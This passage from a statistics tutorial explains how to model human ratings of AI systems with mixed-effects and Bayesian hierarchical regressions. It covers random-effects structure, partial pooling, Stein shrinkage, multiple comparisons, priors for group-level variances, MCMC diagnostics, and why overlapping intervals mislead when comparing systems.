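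Many studies ask raters to compare systems directly. In *LearnLM*, experts first scored each AI tutor separately, then answered comparative questions, such as which one had tutored better, on a seven-point scale. *LearnLM* describes the same two random effects for both kinds of question, one for the participant (here, the expert) and one for the scenario. If these are intercepts, they allow for differing preferences in the comparative answers, which provide the headline results. In the separate scores they would capture only leniency, so subtracting one tutor's mean score from another's would not account for differing preferences. The description mentions no term for the conversation pair, although about three experts reviewed each pair.

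The intercept in a comparative model measures a preference for one system over the other only if the analyst codes the answers by system. *LearnLM*'s questions referred to the "first" and "second" tutor, which appeared in random order. If the outcome were coded as "second minus first", a rater's intercept would measure their tendency to favour whichever tutor came second.

In one study, listeners heard two synthetic voices speak the same line and chose one. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) models these choices with both an intercept for each listener's tendency to favour the first or second clip and a separate term for that listener's view of each speech system. Choices need a different type of regression from ratings, but the same terms can be used for both. For B − A differences,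 the formula `difference ~ 1 + order + (1 + order | rater)` includes both effects if order is −½ when A came first and +½ when B did. The rater's intercept is the preference between systems, and the slope is the habit of favouring one position.

### Reading the terms off the design

Barr and colleagues give rules for deciding which terms a design calls for. A unit such as a rater needs an intercept if it supplies more than one observation. It needs a slope for system if it supplies more than one observation for each system. For single ratings, the rules work out like this:

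| What the design looks like | Terms |
|---|---|
| Each rater scores both systems several times | Rater intercept and slope |
| Each rater scores each system once | Rater intercept |
| Each rater scores only one system, several times | Rater intercept |
| Each participant talks once with each system; several raters read each conversation | Participant intercept, and either a participant slope or a conversation term |
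| Each participant talks several times with each system; several raters read each conversation | Participant intercept and slope, and a conversation term |
| Several participants use each scenario with both systems | Scenario intercept and slope |

In the second row, a slope could not be distinguished from the residual. In the third, each rater sees only one system, so the data cannot show a rater's preference between systems. Rater leniency also no longer cancels when systems are compared, so the model needs a rater intercept to account for it.

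The third row applies to things as well as people. Girard and colleagues used eight voices for each speech system, and no two systems shared a voice. The standard deviation between voices of the same system was 0.82 times that between systems when listeners judged which agent sounded more human, and 0.73 times when they judged which agent they would rather talk to. With only one voice per system, the study could not have shown whether a system was rated highly because of the system itself or because of its voice. Leaving the voices out of the model would have been pseudoreplication again.

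Not every predictor needs slopes. A study might include conversation length just to reduce noise. Barr and colleagues suggest, based on a few informal simulations, that such control variables don't need slopes as long as they don't interact with the comparison of interest.

Suppose an organiser asks whether B's lead is larger among teachers than among parents, which is an interaction between system and rater group. Each rater is one or the other, so no rater can have a slope for that interaction, and the original guideline was that none is needed. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, soon called this guideline technically correct but inadequate. The model still needs each rater's slope for system. Without it, the model would treat ten ratings from one teacher who is enthusiastic about B as ten independent pieces of evidence about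 teachers.

### The dispute over how many terms to include

These rules can produce very large models, and statisticians disagree about whether to fit them in full. For studies that test a hypothesis chosen in advance, Barr and colleagues recommend the *maximal* model, which has every intercept and slope the design allows. They argue that the design determines which observations depend on each other. A slope that exists can easily go undetected in a small data set, so failing to detect one is a poor reason to drop it.

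Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, object that this caution makes real effects harder to detect. They simulated experiments with 50 people and 20 items in which everyone had the same slope. The maximal model detected a real effect 36% of the time, against 46% for the intercepts-only model, and its false positive rate was 3% instead of the intended 5%. They prefer to start with the maximal model and remove terms until the fit becomes clearly worse, but say they are not proposing "a new dogma".

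Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, are more concerned about unstable fits. They reanalysed an experiment with 56 people, 32 items and three manipulations, for which the maximal model has 72 variances and correlations. The software took 39,004 steps to fit it. The estimates looked reasonable, but the model allowed people to vary along eight dimensions, and four accounted for all the estimated variation between them. The final model had three variances and one correlation, and it led to the same conclusions about the manipulations as the maximal model.

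The two sets of simulations assumed very different amounts of variation in the slopes. Barr and colleagues drew the slope variances and the residual variance from the same range, so on average they were equal. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* criticises their simulations for using larger effects and stronger correlations than real data usually show. In the simulations by Matuschek and colleagues, the slope variance never exceeded 16% of the residual variance, and with 50 people and 20 items, dropping terms helped mainly when the slope variance was below about 2% of the residual variance.

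Ratings of AI output may well be closer to the first case. In the invented study, the slope variances are 63% of the residual variance for participants and 50% for raters. Sadab and Sakhawat's figures for the emoji ratings imply about 21% for raters, although this estimate is rough because there were only three raters. With slope variances of that size, dropping the slopes gains little power and risks many false positives.

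Selecting terms by fit also has the weakness that it can only choose among the models someone thought to try. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), language models responded to moral dilemmas alone or in groups, and the researchers compared three sets of random effects. The best-fitting set let the effect of repetition vary between dilemmas. None of the three let the difference between solo and group answers vary between dilemmas, although the main comparison depends on that slope. The same caution applies to HiBayES, since Luettgau and colleagues include formal comparison of candidate models in the method.

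*DEPART* chose its slopes partly by subject knowledge. Language models split text into tokens differently, and earlier research suggested that this penalises different languages in different models, so *DEPART* gave each model its own slope for the tokenisation predictor. The other predictors described only the languages. The researchers saw no reason for the effects of these predictors to differ between models, and adding model-specific slopes for them didn't improve predictions.

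If a full model won't fit, both sides recommend first removing the correlations between intercepts and slopes. In lme4, a double bar does this, as in `(1 + x || rater)`. If x is coded 0 for A and 1 for B, a model without correlations assumes that raters differ at least as much in their scores of B as in their scores of A. Coding A as −½ and B as +½ treats the systems alike. Barr and colleagues would drop even the intercepts before the slope for the comparison of interest.

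Bayesian fitting removes part of the problem. When the data contain little information about a variance, maximum likelihood may estimate it as exactly zero, and the standard error then leaves out that source of variation. A Bayesian fit averages over the variance's plausible values instead. A *regularising* prior, which favours moderate values, also keeps correlations away from −1 and +1. When Bates, Kliegl and colleagues refitted the 72-parameter model with a prior centred on zero correlation, the correlations moved towards zero and the estimated effects of the manipulations hardly changed.

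Matuschek and colleagues note that maximal models usually converge in Bayesian software, but leave open whether fitting them makes sense. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* concludes that it doesn't, because the Bayesian fit gave no more evidence for the extra terms than the lme4 fit had. *Bayesian linear mixed models using Stan* (Sorensen and Vasishth, 2015) teaches the method by starting with a two-condition experiment and building up to more complex ones.

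With two systems, participants and raters each need only two variances and one correlation, so there is little reason to leave anything out. With eight systems, the simpler `(1 | rater:system)` term keeps the essential protection and adds only one variance. Neither version can make up for a shortage of raters. Three or four raters give little information about how widely preferences vary, so the width of the interval depends heavily on the prior for that spread.

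## What is partial pooling, and what does it change?

The regression has a preference term for each of the 24 raters, but each rater in the invented study judges only five pairs, which is little evidence about one person. In the two assessments shown earlier, rater R03 preferred B by an average of 1.5 points. Suppose R03's mean over all five pairs is also 1.5. (Five whole numbers can't average exactly 1.5, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The average rater prefers B by 0.33 points. How strongly does R03 really prefer B?

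*Complete pooling* gives every rater the same value, here 0.33. *No pooling* treats each rater as a separate study and gives 1.5. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) describes partial pooling as a compromise between these extremes.

No pooling exaggerates how much raters differ. Raters' real preferences have a variance of 0.4, while participants and residual error add 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 to the variance of each difference. Averaging a rater's five differences reduces that added variance to 2.1/5 = 0.42. The raw means of the 24 raters therefore have a variance of about 0.82, roughly twice that of their real preferences. A rater with a very high mean probably has a strong preference, but noise has probably raised the mean too.

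### The weight on a rater's own ratings

Let θ be a rater's real preference, ȳ the mean of that rater's differences, and μ the average preference of all raters. The variance of θ between raters is τ². The sampling variance of ȳ is V, which measures how much the mean would vary if the same rater judged new sets of pairs. A compromise moves from the average towards the rater's own mean by some fraction w:

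estimate = μ + w(ȳ − μ)

Subtracting θ gives the error of this estimate:

error = w(ȳ − θ) − (1 − w)(θ − μ)

The first bracket is sampling noise and the second is the rater's real departure from the average. They are independent, so the average squared error over many raters is

w²V + (1 − w)²τ²

This is smallest when wV = (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

If preferences and noise are both normally distributed, the same formula gives the Bayesian posterior mean. For R03 the weight is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.42) = 0.49, and the estimate is 0.33 + 0.49 × 1.17 = 0.90.

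The table shows the same calculation for raters with a raw mean of 1.5 but different workloads. The last three columns give each method's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for raters in general.

| Pairs judged | Weight | Partially pooled estimate | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
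| 5 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

With five pairs per rater, using the average for everyone and using each rater's own mean are about equally bad, and partial pooling is clearly better than either. With one pair, partial pooling is only slightly better than using the average for everyone, and with 50 it hardly differs from using each rater's own mean.

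The full regression estimates R03's preference a little better than this formula does, because two other raters scored each of R03's pairs, and their scores help separate the participant's contribution from R03's preference. If the participants' contributions were known exactly, R03's weight would rise to 0.56. But a real analysis has to estimate μ and the variances, and uncertainty about the group-level standard deviation makes the weights uncertain too.

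*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied the same weight to 1,394 people who had rated language models' answers from 0 to 100. A reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, scored the same answers, and Raj fitted lines to convert its scores into people's ratings. On ratings not used to fit the lines, the typical error was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with a separate line for each person, and 23.33 with partially pooled lines. Most of the improvement came from pooling the height of each line, which corresponds to leniency.

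The gain over separate lines is small, but these people had each given between 6 and 144 ratings. When Raj limited the number of ratings per person, separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the common line, while partially pooled lines beat it with five or more. With about three, partial pooling did worse than the common line. It could not do worse on average with the correct variances, so the weights were probably estimated poorly from so few ratings.

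### Stein's result

The derivation above assumes that the raters' preferences come from a common distribution, but the advantage of shrinking estimates doesn't depend on that assumption. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, trace the theory to a 1955 result by Charles Stein. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate three or more true means from sample means with normally distributed noise. Stein proved that another method has a lower expected total squared error than using each sample mean as it stands, whatever the true means are and even if the quantities are unrelated.

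Willard James and Stein later gave a simple formula, which Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain as partial pooling with an estimated weight. For k sample means that all have sampling variance V, the weight is

w = 1 − (k − 2)V/S

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the sample means and the point towards which they shrink. If the true means do come from a common distribution centred on that point, S is about k(τ² + V). The fraction is then close to V/(τ² + V), which leaves the weight from the previous section. An analyst who shrinks towards the average of the sample means has to estimate that average too, so k − 3 replaces k − 2 and the method needs at least four means.

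Efron and Morris tested the method on baseball. They used the batting averages (hits per at-bat) of 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. After converting the averages to a scale on which the noise had a variance of about 1, they calculated a weight of only 0.21 for each player's own average, so most of the early differences between players were luck. The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, and shrinking improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

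Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew to be an exceptional hitter. Clemente started the season at .400, and shrinking lowered his estimate to .290. He hit .346 over the rest of the season, so the raw average was slightly closer. Stein's guarantee covers only the total error. For a single unusual member of a group of k, the expected squared error can be as much as k/4 times that of the raw mean, or 4.5 times with 18 players. Efron and Morris reduced this risk by capping how far any estimate could move. One version of the cap gave Clemente .334 and also lowered the total error in this data set to about 4.5.

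### Unequal amounts of data

The baseball players had equal numbers of at-bats, but rating data often have unequal counts. Efron and Morris's second example used blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate had 29.3% more infections than expected for its residents' ages, with a standard error of 30.4 percentage points. The next city had 21.4% more, with a standard error of 3.9. Partial pooling reduced the first figure to 3.5% and the second only to 19.2%, so the first city dropped to twelfth place.

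The same happens with raters. In the uneven version of the invented study, half of the raters judge two pairs and the other half judge eight. A rater's raw mean gets a weight of 0.28 in the first group and 0.60 in the second. A rater with two pairs and a raw mean of 2.0 gets an estimate of 0.79, while one with eight pairs and a raw mean of 1.5 gets 1.04. Anyone who sorted the raw means to find the strongest supporters of B would mainly find raters with few ratings.

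Unequal workloads also change the best way to calculate the overall average. A plain average of all the rows gives a rater with eight pairs four times as much influence as a rater with two. But each additional pair from the same rater adds less information about raters in general, so the regression weights each rater's mean by roughly 1/(τ² + V). This gives the rater with eight pairs about 2.2 times as much influence as the rater with two.

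Imbalance causes more trouble when different people rate different systems, or rate one system at different times. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored an AI agent's recordings in fortnightly batches. Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, while batch and reviewer identity together explained 16.2%. A change of reviewers could therefore look like a change in the agent. The study estimated a separate, unpooled effect for each reviewer and recommended having reviewers overlap within batches.

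Partial pooling does not replace the need for systems to share raters. If the model gives a rater's leniency a weight of 0.5, it removes only about half of that leniency from the comparison, and the rest still favours the system with the more lenient raters.

### Individual estimates and the overall average

Partial pooling improves the estimates for individual raters. Making the interval for the average appropriately wide depends on estimating how much people vary, which an analyst can do without shrinking anyone's estimate, for example with clustered standard errors.

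In the invented study, the two effects go in opposite directions. For R03, partial pooling narrows the 95% interval from 0.23–2.77 to 0.01–1.79, if the average and the variances are known. For the average preference, allowing for variation between participants and raters raises the standard error from 0.144 to 0.206. Shrinkage does not cause this increase. Every rater has the same number of pairs, so the shrunken estimates still average 0.33.

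Confusing the two can produce a serious error. Suppose an analyst saves the 24 partially pooled estimates and then treats them as data in a second calculation. Shrinking has roughly halved the distances between them, so the standard error of their mean comes out at about 0.09. The raw means give 0.185, the earlier figure for raters alone. The analyst would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about the average, even though the estimates for individuals are more accurate.

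Gelman and colleagues give an example where more data made the average effect less certain. They analysed a programme for premature babies that ran at eight sites, and artificially increased the number of children at one site from 138 to 300 while keeping its estimated effect the same. This strengthened the evidence that the effect really varied between sites. Because the eight sites represented a wider population, the uncertainty about the average effect increased.

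### Many comparisons at once

An analyst who compares all 276 pairs of 24 raters will find some large differences by chance. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in such a set of comparisons. With eight independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, it is 34%. The traditional Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which widens every interval and makes real differences harder to detect.

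Partial pooling moves the estimates closer together instead. For example, two raters with five pairs each might have raw means that differ by 2.0 points. Without pooling, and ignoring any participants they share, the standard error of the difference is 0.92. The difference is therefore 2.2 standard errors from zero and counts as significant. Pooling multiplies the difference by w, or 0.49, but multiplies its standard error only by √w, or 0.70. The new difference is 0.98 with a standard error of 0.64, so it is 1.5 standard errors from zero and no longer significant.

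Gelman and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test, in eight schools. The raw estimates were a gain of 28 points for school A, with a standard error of 15, and a loss of 3 points for school C. With the hierarchical model, the estimates were gains of 11 and 6 points. The researchers then simulated 1,000 such studies with small real differences between the schools. They found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations with separate estimates, and in 5% with the hierarchical model. Only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign with separate estimates, compared with 89% with the hierarchical model. However, only 0.5% of all comparisons were significant with the hierarchical model, compared with 7% with separate estimates.

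In the blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), Gelman explains that the claim in its title depends on the prior matching the real distribution of effects. With many comparisons, a hierarchical model can estimate the spread of that distribution from the data, but the estimate and the assumed shape may still be wrong.

Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested whether hierarchical models keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. They simulated 2,016 scenarios 100 times each, with 5 to 20 groups, and made some pairs of groups exactly equal. The rate exceeded 5% in about 73% of the scenarios, though it was never higher than without the hierarchy. Errors were most common when pooling was weak and when groups had unequal amounts of data. The 73% partly reflects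 the choice of scenarios, because some had up to 1,000 observations per group or very large differences between groups, which leave almost nothing to pool.

*Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) reports more favourable simulations, in which a hierarchical model kept the family-wise error rate below a 2.5% limit for up to ten comparisons. A hierarchical model can therefore control the error rate, but whether it does depends on the data and the decision rule. Ogle and colleagues measured pooling on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and found that 20 groups with equal amounts of data needed pooling of up to about 0.64 to keep the rate at 5%. Pooling in the invented study is roughly 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 on that scale, so comparing all 276 pairs of raters would probably still give a family-wise error rate above 5%.

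The two sides also disagree about which errors matter. Gelman and colleagues doubt that two effects in social research are ever exactly equal, so they worry about getting the sign or size of a difference wrong. Ogle and colleagues count the times an analysis finds a difference between groups that are equal. This second kind of error is more relevant to someone comparing two nearly identical versions of a chatbot.

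Pooling raters does not shrink the estimated differences between systems. The regressions in the previous section estimate each system's average as an ordinary coefficient, so a study of eight systems still has 28 pairwise comparisons without that protection. To pool the systems as well, an analyst can replace those coefficients with `(1 | system)`, which treats the systems as draws from a common distribution. A study of only two systems has just one comparison and too little information to estimate that distribution.

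### When people are not interchangeable

Pulling R03 towards 0.33 makes sense if the analyst has no prior information that distinguishes R03 from the other raters. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*. The raters may differ a great deal, as long as the analyst has no information beforehand about which ones should have higher values. Formally, swapping the raters' labels would not change the probability distribution that the analyst assigns to their preferences.

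Now suppose that four of the 24 raters are experienced teachers and the rest are novices. The teachers notice something good about B's teaching and prefer it by 1.5 points on average, while the novices prefer it by only 0.10. The overall average is still 0.33, and the variance between raters can still be 0.4, of which 0.27 comes from the gap between the two groups. A model that doesn't include teaching experience as a predictor will pull a teacher with a raw mean of 1.5 down to 0.90. It will do much the same to the other three, so both the teachers' individual estimates and the average of those estimates will understate how strongly they prefer B.

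The remedy is a *group-level predictor*, a variable that describes the raters themselves. If `expert` equals 1 for teachers and 0 for novices, the regression becomes

`rating ~ 1 + x * expert + (1 + x | participant) + (1 + x | rater)`

The term `x * expert` gives teachers and novices separate averages for both leniency and preference, so the model now pulls each rater towards the average of their own group. The remaining variance between raters within a group is only 0.13, so the weight on a rater's own mean falls to 0.23. A teacher with a raw mean of 1.5 stays at 1.5, while a novice with the same raw mean gets 0.42. The model now assumes only that raters are exchangeable *within* each group. But with four teachers, the standard error of their average is at least 0.37.

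Gelman and colleagues used the same approach for eight cognitive tests in the study of premature babies. The children took the tests at different ages, and some tests measured verbal skills. Treating the tests as exchangeable would have ignored those known differences, so the researchers added age and verbal content as predictors of the programme's effect.

A predictor can only describe differences that someone has thought to record. If nobody notices that a group is unusual, partial pooling may hide it further by pulling its estimate towards the others. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a method that uses a few human scores to correct an AI judge's scores. The method fits a separate line for each scoring guide, relating the judge's scores to the human ones. With five human-scored examples per guide, the slopes are very uncertain, so the method partially pools them.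 It also treats a slope below about 0.3 as a warning that the judge's scores no longer follow human opinion on that guide. But partial pooling pulls unusually low slopes up towards the others, so with few examples the warning may not appear.

Raj raises a similar concern about people. Estimates for raters with few ratings move furthest towards the average, and if those raters come mostly from under-represented populations, the model will understate how those populations differ. Shrinkage helped 71.9% of the raters in *PEBS* and hurt 28.1%, and Raj recommends checking minority raters separately when their views matter to a decision. Demographic predictors would have helped little there. Of six characteristics, including age, region and education, only gender was clearly associated with how people used the scale, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in their leniency.

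## Which priors does the model need, and how should its intervals be read?

The calculations so far used known variances, but real estimates of how much people differ are rough. Suppose the true standard deviation of the raters' real preferences is 0.63 points, and the 24 raters' observed mean preferences have a variance of 0.82, exactly as expected. If all values are equally credible beforehand, the 95% credible interval for that standard deviation still runs from about 0.2 to 1.1 points.

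Maximum likelihood is a *plug-in* method, meaning it calculates the standard error as if its single best estimate of the spread were correct. A Bayesian fit instead averages over plausible values of the spread, and the difference is largest when there are few raters.

### When the estimated spread is zero

In a pilot for the invented study, twenty participants talk with both systems, and four raters judge five pairs each, with no overlap. The raters' mean preferences for B are −0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, so B leads by 0.30 on average.

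These four means have a variance of 0.33. Noise alone would give them a variance of 2.1/5 = 0.42, even if all raters had the same real preference. Subtracting the noise leaves −0.09 for real differences between raters. A variance can't be negative, so the fit returns exactly zero, which is called a *boundary estimate*. With the variances of the invented study, lme4's default method would return zero in about a third of such pilots.

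With a rater variance of zero, the standard error is √(0.42/4) = 0.324 and the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.94. With the true rater variance of 0.4, the standard error would be √(0.82/4) = 0.453 and the interval would run from −0.59 to 1.19. The interval based on the zero estimate is more than a quarter too narrow, only because the four raters happened to have similar means. Liu (2025), in *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models*, reviews earlier simulations and reports that maximum likelihood estimates of these variances are especially unreliable with fewer than about 30 groups, where they can be zero but can also lead to intervals that are too wide.

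An estimate of zero is weak evidence that raters agree. The pilot's four means are about two thirds as probable if the standard deviation is 0.63 as they are if it is zero. For any given standard deviation τ, the posterior for B's lead is a bell curve with

variance = (τ² + 0.42)/4

The Bayesian fit averages these curves, weighting each by the posterior probability of its τ. Some of the weight falls on values of τ well above zero, so the interval is wider than the plug-in one. How much wider depends on the prior for τ.

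### Priors for the group-level standard deviations

The full regression needs priors for the two coefficients, the residual standard deviation, four group-level standard deviations and two correlations. Some of these priors hardly matter. For example, a normal prior for B's lead, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, moves the estimate in the main study only from 0.33 to 0.32. The priors for the group-level standard deviations matter more, because the data contain less information about those standard deviations.

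Analysts often used to give the variance an *inverse-gamma* prior because it simplifies the computation. Software examples often set both of its parameters to 0.001, supposedly to make it neutral. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) showed that it isn't neutral. The data can never rule out a group-level variance of zero, so a prior with a sharp peak near zero pulls the posterior there. In the study of coaching in eight schools, a uniform prior on the standard deviation gave a posterior that supported values up to about 20 test points. An inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 1 had most of its probability between 0.5 and 5, and the resulting posterior was mostly the same as the prior.

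Gelman recommended starting with a uniform prior on the standard deviation, unless there are fewer than about five groups. With only three of the eight schools, the uniform prior left a long tail of unreasonably high values. For such cases he suggested the *half-t* family:

p(τ) ∝ [1 + (τ/A)²/ν]^(−(ν + 1)/2)

Here A is the scale, and the degrees of freedom ν control how quickly the tail falls. Setting ν = 1 gives the *half-Cauchy* prior, which is broad near zero and falls slowly, so strong data can still support a large value. For the three schools, Gelman set A to 25 points, a little above the standard deviation he expected. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) also argues for replacing the inverse-gamma with the half-Cauchy as the default, partly because the half-Cauchy's estimates have good long-run properties.

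As ν increases, the half-t approaches the *half-normal*, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. Gelman later moved towards this prior. In the blog post *3 new priors you can’t do without*, he recommends rescaling the data so that a difference of 1 is large, then using a half-normal prior with scale 1. He says his earlier flat priors led to overestimated variances and wasted real information. In *Options for Priors on Random Effects with Non-Centered Parameterizations*, a discussion on the forum for the Bayesian software Stan, one contributor also prefers the half-normal for its tighter tail, but finds that both work reasonably well if the scale is sensible.

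The half-Cauchy's heavy tail is hard to justify on a seven-point scale. With scale 1, it puts about 10% probability on standard deviations above 6 points, although no two scores can differ by more than 6. The half-normal with the same scale puts only 5% probability on values above 1.96.

An analyst can choose the scale by working out how much it implies people differ. For a half-normal prior with scale φ, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) calculates that the difference between two groups has a median size of 0.52φ and a 95% chance of being below 3.09φ. With φ = 1, two raters' preferences would typically differ by about half a point and rarely by more than three, which seems reasonable for the invented study.

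The same prior would be far too narrow for ratings from 0 to 100. In *PRISM-X*, the participants' intercepts had a standard deviation of 12 points, which a half-normal prior with scale 1 would practically rule out. In *Prior recommendation for scale parameters in hierarchical models too strong?*, a Stan user described a milder version of this problem, with estimated standard deviations often far above 1. The reply was that the recommended priors assume parameters on roughly a unit scale.

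A prior can also be much stronger than its description suggests. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors "mildly informative", but one of them is a half-normal with scale 0.1 for the spread between two domains, coding and reasoning. By the calculation above, that prior implies a 95% chance that the domains differ by less than 0.31 on the model's log-odds scale. The estimated scores, 47% and 84%, are about 1.8 apart on that scale. Thousands of test questions overrode the prior, but with a few dozen, the prior could have pulled the two scores much closer together.

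### Checking sensitivity to the prior

With few groups, the simplest safeguard is to refit the model with other reasonable priors. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) suggests half-Cauchy or uniform priors on the standard deviation. The table shows results for the pilot's four raters under several priors, assuming a known noise variance and a flat prior on B's lead.

| Prior for the standard deviation of raters' preferences | 95% interval for B's lead |
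|---|---|
| None (plug-in estimate of zero) | −0.34 to 0.94 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | −0.45 to 1.05 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | −0.59 to 1.19 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | −0.61 to 1.21 |
| Uniform | −1.14 to 1.74 |

The uniform prior gives an interval more than twice as wide as the plug-in one, because it leaves an almost 5% probability that the standard deviation exceeds 3 points. All five intervals include zero, so they all support the same conclusion. But if each rater's mean had been 0.7 points higher, B would have led by 1.0, and only the interval from the uniform prior would have included zero. Reporting just one of these results would hide how much it depended on the prior.

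The choice of prior matters much less with the 24 raters of the main study. The same four priors, applied to the raters' means alone, give standard errors between 0.178 and 0.193, compared with the plug-in value of 0.185.

An earlier evaluation with similar raters can supply a more informative prior. Liu similarly used the variance in science scores from 273 schools to set the prior for a sample of 30. This reduced the uncertainty considerably, but the 30 schools came from the same 273, so the prior was bound to suit them. Liu's simulations also centred the informative priors on the true variances, which Liu describes as a best case. A prior from a different rater pool could be wrong, and if it is also narrow, it can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

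### How the software computes the posterior

The pilot is simple enough to calculate directly. The full regression has an intercept and a slope for each of 40 participants and 24 raters, plus nine other parameters, which makes 137 unknowns. No simple formula gives their posterior, so the software draws samples from it using *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. It starts from one set of values for the unknowns and repeatedly moves to a new set, following rules that make it visit each region of values in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The resulting sequence of draws is called a *chain*. If B's lead is above zero in 94% of the draws, the posterior probability that B is better is about 94%.

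During the first part of each chain, the *warmup*, the software tunes its step size and moves away from its starting point. The analyst discards these draws. Luettgau and colleagues run four chains, each with 2,000 warmup draws followed by 2,000 to 4,000 draws that they keep.

Several diagnostics show whether the draws represent the posterior properly. *R-hat* compares chains that started in different places. It is roughly the square root of the ratio of the variance of all the draws together to the average variance within a chain. If four chains for B's lead each had a standard deviation of 0.2 but were centred on 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, R-hat would be about 1.08, so the chains would not yet agree. Liu required values below 1.05, while Luettgau and colleagues aim for 1.00.

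Successive draws resemble each other, so 4,000 draws contain less information than 4,000 independent ones. The sampler's *effective sample size* is the equivalent number of independent draws. With an effective size of 4,000 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.206, the simulation error in the estimated lead is 0.206/√4,000, or about 0.003. Running the chains for longer reduces this error but not the posterior standard deviation, which comes from having few people. The ratings have a separate effective sample size, 59 in the invented study, which doesn't depend on the sampler.

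*Divergences* are warnings from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the type of sampler that Stan and HiBayES use. It simulates a smooth path through the posterior, and a divergence means the path has gone badly wrong. This often happens in hierarchical models when a group-level standard deviation is close to zero. All the raters' preferences must then be very close to the average, so the sampler has to move from a wide region into a narrow one. If it can't, the draws underrepresent small standard deviations and the results are biased. Luettgau and colleagues therefore want few divergences, ideally none.

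A *non-centred parameterisation* often solves the problem. The usual version of the model draws each rater's preference R₁ from a bell curve with standard deviation τ. The non-centred version writes

R₁ = τ × z

where z comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model is the same, but the sampler now explores τ and z, and the range of plausible z values no longer has to shrink with τ. When each rater supplies many ratings, the original version can work better.

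Good diagnostics mean that the software has accurately computed the posterior of the chosen model. They don't show whether the model includes the right terms, so an intercepts-only regression can pass them all.

### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare two systems by checking whether their intervals overlap. Suppose A has a mean rating of 4.5 and B has a mean of 5.0, with the variances of the invented study. The mean of a single system includes the variation in leniency as well as half of each person's preference between the systems, so its variance is

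(0.3 + 0.5/4)/40 + (0.6 + 0.4/4)/24 + 0.8/120 = 0.0465

Each mean has a standard error of 0.2155, so the interval for A runs from 4.08 to 4.92 and the interval for B from 4.58 to 5.42. The difference between the means is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.206. Its interval runs from 0.10 to 0.90 and excludes zero, even though the intervals for A and B overlap by about a third of a point.

Overlap between the two systems' intervals is misleading here for two reasons. First, the same people rated both systems, so most of the uncertainty about their leniency cancels in the difference. Second, even with separate groups of people, the standard error of the difference would be 0.305, less than the sum of the two standard errors, 0.431. The interval for the difference excludes zero once the lead reaches 0.40, but the systems' intervals overlap until it reaches 0.84, so someone who looked only for overlap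 would dismiss every lead in between.

A Bayesian fit makes it easy to correctly calculate an interval for the difference between A and B. The analyst subtracts A's mean from B's in every posterior draw and takes the 95% interval of the differences.

### Showing that two systems are equivalent

Luettgau and colleagues go further and use overlap to conclude that two AI models perform equally well. They compare the models' *highest posterior density intervals*, the narrowest intervals that hold 95% of the posterior. If the intervals don't overlap, they conclude that the models differ. If the wider interval contains the narrower one, they call the models equivalent. They treat partial overlap as inconclusive.

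The first part of this rule is safe but too strict. If two bell-shaped posteriors have intervals that don't overlap, the interval for their difference always excludes zero. The main comparisons in *HiBayES* have non-overlapping intervals, such as 34–40% and 47–53% correct on a coding benchmark. The part about partial overlap, however, would miss the half-point lead in the example above.

The rule for equivalence is wrong. Suppose B has a mean of 4.6 and a standard error of 0.2, and a third system, C, has a mean of 4.5 and a standard error of 0.6 because only a few other people rated it. The interval for C, 3.32 to 5.68, contains the interval for B, 4.21 to 4.99, so the rule would call the systems equivalent. But the difference between them is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.63, and its interval runs from −1.14 to 1.34, so either system could be more than a point better. Fewer ratings of C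 would widen its interval and make the rule more likely to call the systems equivalent.

For bell-shaped posteriors, complete overlap guarantees only that the interval for the difference includes zero, which is as inconclusive as a non-significant test. In a balanced study, the rule would also hardly ever classify two copies of the same chatbot as equivalent, because A and B have equally wide intervals and neither can contain the other unless their posterior means are identical.

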